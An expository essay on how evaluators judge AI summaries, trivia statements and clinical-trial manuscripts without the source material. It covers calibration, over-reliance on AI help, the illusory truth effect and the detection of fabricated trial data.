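# Judging an output without access to the ground truth it describes

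## What the evaluator cannot see, and how the judgment is measured

People often have to decide whether a text is right without the material that would settle the question. A journal editor reads a manuscript without seeing the patient records. A patient reads a translated leaflet without knowing the original language. People who use language models for summaries, answers and research reports face the same problem, as do the workers whom AI companies pay to rate model outputs and the models that grade other models. In each case, an *evaluator* (the person or model that decides) judges an *output* (the text) without the *source* (the material that would show whether the output is right).

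In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 summarize 100 recent books and hired four experienced proofreaders, who saw only the summaries, to mark every confusing passage. Each summary took about half an hour to mark and paid $15. The proofreaders marked 1,193 faults, such as characters who appear without explanation, sudden jumps in time and contradictions. When they checked one another's marks, they upheld 79.7% of them. They were competent evaluators, but they couldn't tell whether a summary matched its book, so a clearly written summary that invented a divorce would have passed.

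By contrast, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new novels for pleasure, and asked them to judge 3,158 claims from AI summaries of those novels. Readers marked every claim faithful in only five of the 130 summaries. In one summary, a bereaved mother discovers that her daughter's manuscript has been sold and confronts the culprit. A reader of the book rejected the claim because the confrontation never happens, but someone without access to the book would have had no reason to doubt it.

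### Three barriers between evaluator and source

"The evaluator could not check" can mean three different things, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes evaluators work without the source. The proofreaders did, and researchers often arrange it on purpose. *BlonDe* (2021), a paper on scoring machine translation, had some raters judge how well a translation reads without seeing the original, while others judged its meaning against the original. *BookSum* (2021), a collection of book summaries, told raters of single-paragraph summaries to check the facts against the paragraph. For summaries of chapters and whole books, where the source is longer, its instructions asked only about grammar and flow.

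In other cases the evaluator has the source, but checking against it is too expensive. Kim and colleagues paid $200 to have the five summaries of one book checked, which took about 11 hours even though the annotator had already read the book. Half of the false claims (50.2%) required indirect reasoning to refute, so searching for one contradicting sentence would not have been enough. One annotator remarked that for claims about an author's style, the only accurate citation would be the entire book.

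An evaluator who finds checking laborious may skip it. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), crowd workers rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5, both by preference, without seeing the article, and by coverage of its important content, with the article available. When they had the article, they apparently made little use of it. Across 12 summarization systems, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.926, and both correlated with summary length (0.833 without the article, 0.875 with it). The systems with the most appealing summaries might also have covered the articles best, but two other results count against this explanation. The ratings made with the article correlated slightly negatively (−0.247) with ratings of how closely each summary matched a human-written one, which should measure much the same thing. And in a follow-up with four workers, a worker's own article-free scores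 predicted that worker's article-based scores better (0.404) than the other workers' article-based scores did (0.188).

The remaining barrier is skill. An evaluator may have the source and enough time to read it but still be unable to use it, because they can't read Portuguese or interpret raw trial data. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) distinguishes time from expertise for this reason, and notes that some tasks require both, such as judging a summary of a whole scientific subfield, which would take years of training and many hours of reading.

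These barriers affect models too. Kim and colleagues gave two models from early 2024 a set of 723 claims about books, 69 of them false, and measured how well they found the false ones using F1. This score combines the share of false claims a model finds with the share of the claims it flags that are actually false, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.17 with no text from the book, 0.25 with five retrieved passages and 0.39 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58 with the whole book. Both models are long out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. Supplying the source helped, and the remaining errors came from a lack of skill. A study that gives raters access to the source therefore rules out only one of the three barriers.

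### Fluency, plausibility and overtrust

An evaluator who cannot use the source has to rely on other qualities of the output, such as fluency and plausibility. *Fluency* is how easily a reader takes in a text, and *plausibility* is how well a claim fits what the evaluator already believes. These are separate qualities, and an output can have either without being true.

A sentence can be true but clumsy, such as "It is at 100 of the Celsius degrees that water, at the sea's level, boils." Raters do mark sentences down for clumsy wording. One of Chang and colleagues' proofreaders objected to a sentence in which a woman is heartbroken "despite" her love for a man. The preposition is wrong, but the proofreader could not know whether she is heartbroken in the book.

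The same set of summaries contains a fluent absurdity. In a farewell scene, a man named Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, who is the brothers' mother. The proofreader asked how a mother and son can marry, and needed only general knowledge of families, not the book, to raise that doubt.

General knowledge fails on a plausible falsehood. Wu and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a model to summarize novels piece by piece: it summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* somebody asks the heroine for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage, and wrote that the request was for her hand in marriage. This is fluent, it fits everything a reader knows about Jane Austen, and it is false. During training, moreover, raters judged each summary only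 against the text that the model itself had received, so a rater had no better grounds for doubt than the model had. When Wu and colleagues had people read 40 whole books and rate the final summaries, the ratings came out lower than for any of the partial tasks. They put this down to errors that pile up from level to level. (A whole book is also harder to summarize than a passage, so the drop does not isolate the effect of what raters could see.)

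*Overtrust* is believing an output or an adviser more than its record of accuracy warrants. Because it depends on that record, it can't be detected from the text alone. Suppose a reader believes every claim in an AI summary with 90% confidence. Kim and colleagues' readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, so that confidence is about right. They marked 72% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims as faithful, so the same confidence in its summary is overtrust, even if the two summaries read equally well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability, since models tend to use the same confident wording for fabrications as for facts. Experiments with trivia statements show that ease of reading alone can raise belief.

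### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The most obvious measure of an evaluator is *accuracy*, the share of its decisions that are right, but accuracy can be high even when the evaluator catches no errors. On Kim and colleagues' 723 claims, an evaluator who accepted everything unread would have been right 90.5% of the time and would have missed all 69 false claims. A *false positive* is a wrong output that the evaluator accepts as right, and in most practical settings it is the more harmful kind of error.

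Confidence needs two measures of its own. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the evaluator is right. When a calibrated evaluator assigns 80% confidence to each of a set of claims, about 80% of them are true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to right outputs than to wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

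The *Brier score* responds to both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ that a claim is true and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Consider ten claims of which eight are true, and four evaluators who do not know which eight.

| Evaluator | Stated probability that each claim is true | Brier score | AUC |
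|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% for all ten | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 95% for all ten | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 100% for five claims, all true; 60% for the other five, of which three are true | 0.120 | 0.81 |
| Dev | 60% for the eight true claims, 50% for the two false ones | 0.178 | 1.00 |

Ana misses each true claim by 0.2 and each false one by 0.8, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.160. She is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which claims are false. Ben knows no more than Ana but is more confident. His extra confidence helps him a little on the eight true claims and hurts him more on the two false ones, so his score is worse, at (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.1825.

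Chloe's average confidence is 80%, the same as Ana's, and she is just as well calibrated. But she has found five claims she can be certain of, and doubts only the other five. Her score is (5 × 0 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.120. She improves on Ana's score entirely through discrimination.

Dev sorts the claims perfectly but scores worse than Ana, at (8 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.178, because he is far too underconfident. When an evaluator uses a few fixed confidence levels, the Brier score equals a constant set by the share of true claims (here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. Ben has a penalty of 0.0225 and no credit, Chloe has no penalty and a credit of 0.04, and Dev has the maximum credit of 0.16 but a penalty of 0.178. You therefore can't tell from a single Brier score whether an evaluator is bad at calibration or at discrimination.

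### Reliance on help

An evaluator often has help from an AI assistant's opinion, retrieved passages, or advisers who argue for an answer. In debate experiments, which use such advisers, the evaluator is called the judge. *Over-reliance* is following help when it is wrong, so that the evaluator does worse than without it. *Under-reliance* is failing to use help when it is right.

These are behaviors, while trust is an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person may follow a system without much trusting it, simply to save time. Over-reliance also differs from a false positive. If an evaluator accepts a false claim only because an assistant vouched for it, the error is both. If the evaluator would have accepted the claim anyway, it is only a false positive, and the assistant's help did no harm.

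To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know what the evaluator would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice and found that the field does not agree on how to define over-reliance. An older convention counts any agreement with wrong advice. A newer one, from 2023, counts only cases where the person began with the right answer and abandoned it. Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded decisions both before and after the advice, which makes the stricter count possible.

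Measurement was patchy across the 22 experiments in the same review. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance under that name, 8 reported under-reliance, and 8 asked participants how confident they were. Around ten used newer reliance measures that capture similar things. Even this was a favorable sample, because Raees and Papangelis had excluded experiments that measured only accuracy or agreement with the AI.

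The gaps matter because the measures can change independently. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and an AI to help. With the AI, scores were three points higher, but participants overestimated their own scores by four points, which a study of accuracy alone would have missed.

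*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people on the use of AI assistants. On average, participants in every condition instead underestimated how many of six test questions they would get right, by 0.53 to 0.93 questions. Their confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUC of 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for those who had worked with it. The difference was not statistically significant. The AUC could not be calculated for about 300 of the participants, because it requires at least one right and one wrong answer from each person.

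### The illusion of information adequacy

All this would matter less if evaluators noticed when information was missing and lowered their confidence accordingly. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether they do. In a preregistered online experiment, 1,261 people in the United States read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three points in favor of merging, three in favor of staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only one side's three points, with 503 reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate. Nobody told these two groups that anything was missing.

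People with about half the facts rated their information as highly as the control group, who had all of them. The ratings used a five-question scale from 0 to 1, covering whether the information was sufficient, relevant, important and trustworthy, and the difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). People also felt about equally competent to decide, with scores of 0.81 in the control group and 0.81 and 0.80 in the others. But their decisions depended on what they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who saw the case for merging and about 23% of those who saw the case against.

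Those with half the facts were also more confident that their recommendation was the smartest one, at 71 on a 100-point slider against 65 in the control group. The scenario has no official right answer, so the experiment does not measure accuracy directly. But if we assume that one of the two actions is smarter and treat the slider as a probability, we can calculate the minimum overconfidence. If merging is smarter, about 88% of one half-informed group and 23% of the other chose correctly, or about 56% overall; if staying separate is smarter, the figure is lower. The half-informed were therefore overconfident by at least 15 points on average, and the control group, right at most 55% of the time, by at least 10. Like Ben with his 95%, the half-informed were more confident but no more accurate.

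One objection is that the participants had no way of knowing that the article left anything out, so naturally they felt informed. Gehlbach and colleagues concede this, and also that the articles were artificially one-sided, but reply that life outside the laboratory is often like that. Their reply is fair for a reader of news but weaker for a rater who knows there is a book they have not read, and the experiment does not cover that case.

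Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would last. Most people did keep their original recommendation (64% in one group, 68% in the other), but enough switched that the overall share in favor of merging became indistinguishable from the control group's. Confidence fell from 71 to 67. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that listing one's open questions before judging might also encourage humility, though they did not test this.

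## Trivia statements that are repeated or made easier to read

Most people do not know whether the city of Osorno is in Chile. Psychologists have used trivia like this since the 1970s to study what people rely on when they judge a statement without looking it up. They choose statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, then vary something unrelated to that truth, such as how often a participant has seen the statement or how easy the print is to read. Their best-known finding is the *illusory truth effect*, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before.

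*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) was the first paper to show that repeating a statement makes people more confident that it is true. In three sessions, two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session. Ratings of these rose, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

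### The standard procedure

Later experiments have three phases, which Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) describe in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements, sort them by topic or rate how interesting they are. The retention phase that follows can last minutes or weeks. In the judgment phase, participants rate the truth of a second list, half of it repeated from the first and half new. The truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones.

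*Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) followed this procedure with 296 American adults. Participants first rated how interesting they found 36 statements. Half were false trivia, such as "A hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land", and half were conspiracy theories that people in pretests had found about equally plausible. Immediately afterwards, they rated the truth of those 36 statements and 36 new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Which 36 statements a participant saw first was random, so each statement was repeated for some participants and new for others.

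New trivia statements got an average rating of 2.80 and repeated ones 2.95. For conspiracy theories, the averages were 2.83 and 2.91. Both increases were small but statistically significant. All four averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so participants on the whole still leaned toward "false" after the repetition.

In an earlier experiment, Béna and colleagues found that repetition increased belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories, but their trivia were already more plausible. When Bowes and Fazio matched the two kinds of statement for plausibility, most of that gap disappeared. Their main test of the remaining difference gave p = 0.061, and a second analysis of the individual ratings gave p = 0.044. Repetition probably increases belief more when people have no firm opinion of a statement than when they reject it outright.

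### How large the effect is

To compare experiments that use different rating scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. The result is called *d* or, with a correction for small samples, *g*. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies published up to 2006 and measured the effect of repetition in two ways. Comparing a statement's rating at the second encounter with its rating at the first gave an effect of 0.39. Comparing repeated statements with new ones in the same session gave an effect of 0.53.

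These figures may be too high, because researchers often leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson and colleagues (2022) found statistically significant results in 96% of studies, a suspiciously high share. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) therefore pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Their estimate was *g* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect is real but modest, and it varies a lot between studies. It was 0.41 for standard statements such as trivia and 0.17 for news headlines.

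Ye and colleagues also found no significant difference between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition raises the probability that an evaluator assigns to a claim but does not reliably help the evaluator tell true claims from false ones.

In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also occurs with images. People judged images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were real or AI-generated.

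### People who know the right answer

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) used falsehoods that contradict common knowledge, such as the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised the truth ratings of such statements, including among participants who could name the kilt when asked directly. To explain this, they proposed a model in which people rely first on fluency, or how easy a statement feels to process, and consult what they know only when it doesn't feel easy.

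*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes the model but not the basic finding. Its rival model reverses the order, so that people search their knowledge first and rely on fluency when the search fails. Both models fitted the existing data about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed so that the models predicted different results, strongly favored the knowledge-first model. If that is right, knowledge protects evaluators only when it comes to mind, and they can still miss an error in a statement about something they know.

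It is less clear whether some people resist the effect better than others. Zajdler and Schnuerch note that professional fact-checkers show it too. They also describe a contradictory literature on personality and intelligence, in which some researchers find that a preference for careful deliberation matters and others find that it does not. They suspect that many of these experiments measured each person's susceptibility too crudely to settle the question. The reliability of such a measurement, meaning how well two runs of the same experiment would agree about the same people, is

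$$\rho = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + 2/L}$$

where $L$ is the number of repeated statements each person rates (with as many new ones), and $\gamma$ is the spread of real differences between people divided by the random variation between one person's ratings. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3. With 18 statements of each kind the reliability is 0.45, and with 100 it is 0.82. At 0.45, a true correlation of 0.30 between susceptibility and some perfectly measured trait would appear as 0.20, and a modest study would easily miss it. Adding participants doesn't help, since it only yields a more precise estimate of the wrong number. So the common claim that intelligence gives no protection is weaker than the number of null results would suggest.

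### Statements in easy and difficult print

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but it also makes it familiar, and the reader may remember judging it. To isolate ease of reading, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only the color of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones about as often as chance. They had not seen any of the statements before, so memory could not explain the difference.

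This experiment is the cleanest evidence that ease of reading by itself raises belief, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.13), and recent attempts to find it have had poor results. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments with high-contrast and low-contrast text. They also tested a refinement of the theory, which predicts that a statement seems especially true when it is unexpectedly easy to read after a run of hard ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor the unexpected switches changed their judgments of truth. After pooling their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of color contrast may be less robust than psychologists had believed.

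Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think harder. Hard-to-read fonts could then have been an easy remedy for careless evaluation, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that other researchers have found the result difficult to replicate. So there is good evidence that repetition raises belief, but only weak evidence that typography raises or lowers it.

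### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim easier to think about without changing how the claim is printed. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". They had about three seconds for each name. The photographs made both claims more believable, even though a photograph of a politician at a podium, for example, obviously shows a living person and so might have pushed people toward "alive". The effect was clearest for names participants barely knew.

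Newman and colleagues then replaced some photographs with a few words describing details such as the person's hair, sex and occupation, and an object such as "podium". The descriptions made claims seem truer about as much as the photographs did, which is evidence against the idea that people simply trust photographs. In the final experiment, students judged trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. A picture of macadamia nuts made this claim seem truer, although it contains no information about their ancestry.

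The four experiments were small, with 48 to 92 students each. In a follow-up, *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues ran three larger versions with more than 200 people each. A related photograph shifted people toward "true" by only 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations compared with no photograph. Like repetition, photographs made people more likely to accept claims but had no consistent effect on how well they told true claims from false ones.

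In the same paper, the effect disappeared when each participant saw only one kind of item (all with related photographs, all with unrelated ones, or all without), which limits how far these findings generalize. Newman and colleagues conclude that a claim seems truer when it is easier to process than the claims around it. If so, an evaluator who reads a hundred equally polished summaries should gain little confidence from the polish of any one of them. Dechêne and colleagues had reported a similar disappearance for repetition in a separate 2009 paper. Ye and colleagues could not confirm it, because only five of their 366 effect sizes came from designs where each person saw only repeated or only new statements, and the average for those five was very uncertain (0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61).

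Replications of the photograph effect have been mixed. *A picture corrects a thousand words* (2024) reports no effect among 98 people, either immediately or after 48 hours. But a sample of that size would often miss an effect of 0.2, and King-Nyberg (2025), in *The photo-truthiness effect*, found in six preregistered experiments that people more often judged claims to be true when they were shown with photographs. A better-known claim about pictures, that brain images make readers rate the reasoning of neuroscience articles more highly, has largely failed to replicate. McCabe and Castel reported this effect in 2008, but *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) cites a large replication that found little or no effect.

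### Competing explanations

The most widely held explanation is the *fluency heuristic*, in which people notice how easily they take in a statement and treat that ease as a sign of truth. They don't consider where the ease came from, so a statement gains as much credibility from having appeared on the previous screen as from being well known.

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested the fluency explanation with 1,200 participants, using claims that compare two things. In a claim such as "Lake A is deeper than Lake B", readers first picture Lake A and then compare it with Lake B. A photograph of Lake A should therefore make the claim easier to process, while a photograph of Lake B should interrupt the sequence. If people were instead treating photographs as weak evidence, a photograph of either lake should increase acceptance. Photographs of the first item did increase acceptance, though only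 when that item was hard to picture without help. Photographs of the second item reduced acceptance, which fits the fluency explanation but not the evidence one.

A second explanation is that readers feel they have heard a claim somewhere and assume it must have had some basis. This familiarity is hard to separate from fluency, because ease can create a false sense of familiarity. Newman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people studied a list of words and then had to recognize them. They were more likely to say they had studied "boat" when it ended a sentence about stormy seas than when it ended one about saving money. The sentence about stormy seas made the word easier to anticipate, and people mistook that ease for a memory of having studied it.

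Unkelbach and Rom's *referential theory* (2017) attributes the effect to the content of memory. As Calio, Musch and Nadarevic describe it, people judge a statement by how many corresponding references they have in memory and how well these fit together. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" links the city to the country. On a second reading, the link is already there and agrees with the statement. Ye and colleagues found an effect at least as large when the repetition preserved only the gist (0.63) as when it was word for word (0.36). This fits the referential theory, but it also fits a fluency theory based on how easy a statement is to understand rather than to see. Color contrast is more informative because it makes a statement easier to read without adding to the network of associations. Aktepe and Heck's null result is therefore a problem for the perceptual version of the fluency theory but not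 for the referential theory.

An older and simpler proposal, which *Illusory implications* (2025) traces to Gilbert, is that people at first believe whatever they understand and need additional effort to disbelieve it. This alone doesn't explain the effect of the photographs. A participant understands the claim about macadamia nuts with or without a picture, so default belief should be the same in both cases.

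### When fluency is a reasonable guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defended fluency as a sensible cue to truth. Pantazi and colleagues (2018) cite them for the view that readiness to believe is efficient where most information is accurate. If most statements a person encounters are true, most of those that feel familiar and easy will be true as well.

The logic can be put in terms of odds:

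$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction is the probability that a true statement feels easy to process, divided by the same probability for a false statement. If the fraction is 2 and half of all statements are true, a statement that feels easy has a two in three chance of being true. If the fraction is 1, how easy a statement feels is no evidence of whether it is true.

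Zajdler and Schnuerch give a reason to expect a fraction above 1 in ordinary life, because a fact has one true version and unlimited false ones. Suppose somebody hears 100 remarks about where Osorno is. Forty place it in Chile, and the other 60 are mistakes spread evenly over ten other countries. Most of the remarks are wrong, but the listener has heard "Chile" 40 times and each alternative only six times, so the most familiar answer is still the right one. Repetition can therefore be a better cue than the average honesty of one's sources, as long as their errors are independent.

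Fluency is a poor guide to truth when many people make the same error. If all 60 mistaken speakers had copied the same source and said "Peru", the familiar answer would be wrong. Popular myths and propaganda campaigns work like this. Zajdler and Schnuerch add social media, where algorithms choose what to show people based on what they engaged with before, so a person may see a claim many times without it having any independent support. Fluency also misleads when it comes from presentation, as with a decorative photograph, a chatbot's smoothly written false answer, or a machine translation that reads well but changes the meaning.

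In the experiments, researchers repeat true and false statements equally often, so repetition is no guide to truth. People who rate repeated statements as truer are arguably using a generally good rule in a setting where it can't help. But people generally keep using the rule when it stops working, which weakens this defense. Across Ye and colleagues' studies, the proportion of true statements varied from none to all, and this made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues do cite an experiment in which participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood, and the truth effect then reversed. But that kind of learning depends on finding out which of one's judgments were wrong, and evaluators who never see the source rarely do.

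### What reduces the effect

Ye and colleagues compared studies according to what happened when participants first met the statements.

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants only read or heard the statements | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Participants did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Participants judged whether each statement was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
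| No warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| A warning that some statements might be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| No sign of whether a statement was true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| A sign that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

Asking people to judge truth at first exposure removed most of the effect, probably because the question prompts them to search their knowledge before fluency can mislead them. The benefit seems to wear off after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and colleagues found an effect even though their participants judged truth in every session, since the sessions were two weeks apart. The question also removes only some unearned confidence and doesn't supply facts the evaluator lacks, such as where Osorno is.

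Warnings had little effect. The small difference in the table was not significant once Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, and a warning just before the final judgment made almost no difference (0.38 with one, 0.37 without). This evidence is thin because they knew whether a warning had preceded first exposure for only 204 of the 366 effect sizes and estimated the rest. Zajdler and Schnuerch cite an experiment in which warnings weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. A general warning lowers trust in every statement, but an evaluator needs to know which ones to distrust.

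Signs that a particular statement was false reversed the effect of repetition, so people rated such statements as less true than new ones. The way people received the sign seems to have mattered. Telling participants at the end of the exposure phase which statements were false had the largest effect (−1.12), while labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, had almost none (0.04). These figures come from only seven and five effect sizes, respectively, so the ranking is tentative. Pantazi and colleagues are also less optimistic, citing many experiments in which people kept using information after being told explicitly that it was false.

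In *A picture corrects a thousand words*, participants who learned whether statements were true became better at telling true from false, especially when a photograph accompanied the feedback. But they also became more inclined to answer "true" in general.

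## Clinical-trial manuscripts judged with and without the patient data

Medical journals usually decide whether to publish a clinical trial without seeing the data on individual patients. The editor reads a manuscript that summarizes those data and has to trust that the summary describes real measurements. John Carlisle, a British anesthetist who was an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia* until 2024, judged some trials this way and others with the patient data. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020) reports what he found in 526 trials that assigned patients to treatments at random and were submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020.

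### What the manuscript and the spreadsheet show

A manuscript describes the patients mostly through averages. For each treatment group, it gives the mean and standard deviation of variables such as age and weight at the start of the trial. The typical trial reported five such variables, so an editor had ten means and ten standard deviations to examine for a trial with two groups. The spreadsheet behind the manuscript has a row for each patient and a column for each measurement, and the median spreadsheet that Carlisle received had 4,559 cells.

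Averaging hides most signs of fabrication. Suppose a researcher measures 15 patients, pastes their rows into the spreadsheet twice more and reports a group of 45. The mean age stays the same and the standard deviation barely changes, so nothing in the manuscript looks wrong, even though every patient appears three times in the spreadsheet.

Carlisle searched for patterns like this in Excel. He colored cells by value to make repeats stand out. He also plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied, to find sequences of numbers that recurred further down or in the other treatment group. To judge whether a repetition could be a coincidence, he reshuffled the values by computer and counted how often chance produced anything as similar. He sometimes deleted the digits before the decimal point and examined the rest, which would expose someone who had copied a column and changed 61.3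 to 64.3. He also recalculated the manuscript's averages and statistical tests. Some errors could be found with arithmetic alone. In a later lecture, *Can we trust the data?* (2024), he mentions body mass index values that did not match the patient's height and weight.

The spreadsheet is *evidence*, meaning help that gives the evaluator material to compare with the output but leaves the conclusion to them. It is incomplete, because only the patients could fully settle what happened to them. Carlisle could rarely tell whether a particular value was true, but he could detect patterns that real measurements would be very unlikely to produce.

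He called data false if they were copies of published work, duplicates within the spreadsheet, impossible values or miscalculations, whether or not the authors knew. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led to a retraction if discovered after publication. This label covers incompetence as well as lying, so *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* is wrong to describe his zombies as trials with fabricated data.

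### Detection with and without patient data

Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials for which he had patient data (44%), and in 6 of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript and other documents (2%). He judged 40 of the trials with patient data to be fatally flawed (26%), compared with 3 of those without (1%).

The three fatally flawed trials he caught without a spreadsheet had crude errors or signs of fabrication. One contained data and graphs from a published paper. Another gave 23 p values, 21 of them wrong, with discrepancies of more than 16 orders of magnitude. The third reported 32 patient counts, such as 26 out of 100 with no nausea, and all of them were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, all 32 would be even in about one in four billion trials.

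The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates what the patient data added, because Carlisle did not choose at random which trials to examine closely. At first he asked for spreadsheets only when something made him suspicious, such as improbable averages, copied text or an author with a record of false data. From 2019 the journal routinely asked for data from the countries that submitted the most trials: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

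John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford University, calls the 153 trials a biased sample in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2020), an editorial published with the study. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate for trials in general. Carlisle nevertheless advises journals to assume a 25% chance that a submission is fatally flawed. He found fatal flaws in 43 of 526 submissions, or 8%, but the true figure could be anywhere above that. Ioannidis applies the detection rates for the seven countries to national trial registries and estimates that almost 90,000 registered trials contain false data. Some of those rates come from very small samples, such as seven spreadsheets from Egypt, all with false data.

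The labels are also one person's opinion. Carlisle knew who had written each trial and where, and he more readily distrusted authors who had submitted a zombie before, so two trials with the same flaws could get different labels. No second assessor labeled the trials independently, so nobody knows how often another editor would have agreed. Carlisle wonders whether trials from Japan and South Korea contained as much false data as those from China and Egypt, but he failed to find it. Ioannidis suspects that the rates for the 153 trials are too low, because most of the zombies had blatant problems and a more skillful fabricator would have escaped detection.

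### The policy change of March 2019

A better test is to compare all the trials submitted before the journal changed its policy with all those submitted after it, whether or not Carlisle suspected them.

| | February 2017 to March 2019 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Trials with patient data | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| Trials in which Carlisle found false data | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
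| – among trials with patient data | 8 of 16 | 59 of 137 |
| – among trials without patient data | 4 of 298 | 2 of 75 |
| Trials he judged fatally flawed | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

If false data were equally common in both periods, at least 29% of the earlier trials, or about 90, contained some. Carlisle found 12 of these, so he would have missed about seven in every eight, even though he was already experienced at detecting fraud and was looking for it.

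A change in where the trials came from does not explain the increase. The seven countries supplied 59% of submissions in both periods, and applying each country's later detection rate to the earlier mix of countries gives an overall rate of about 30%. The detection rate rose similarly among submissions from mainland China alone, from 4 of 47 in the earlier period to 23 of 49 in the later one.

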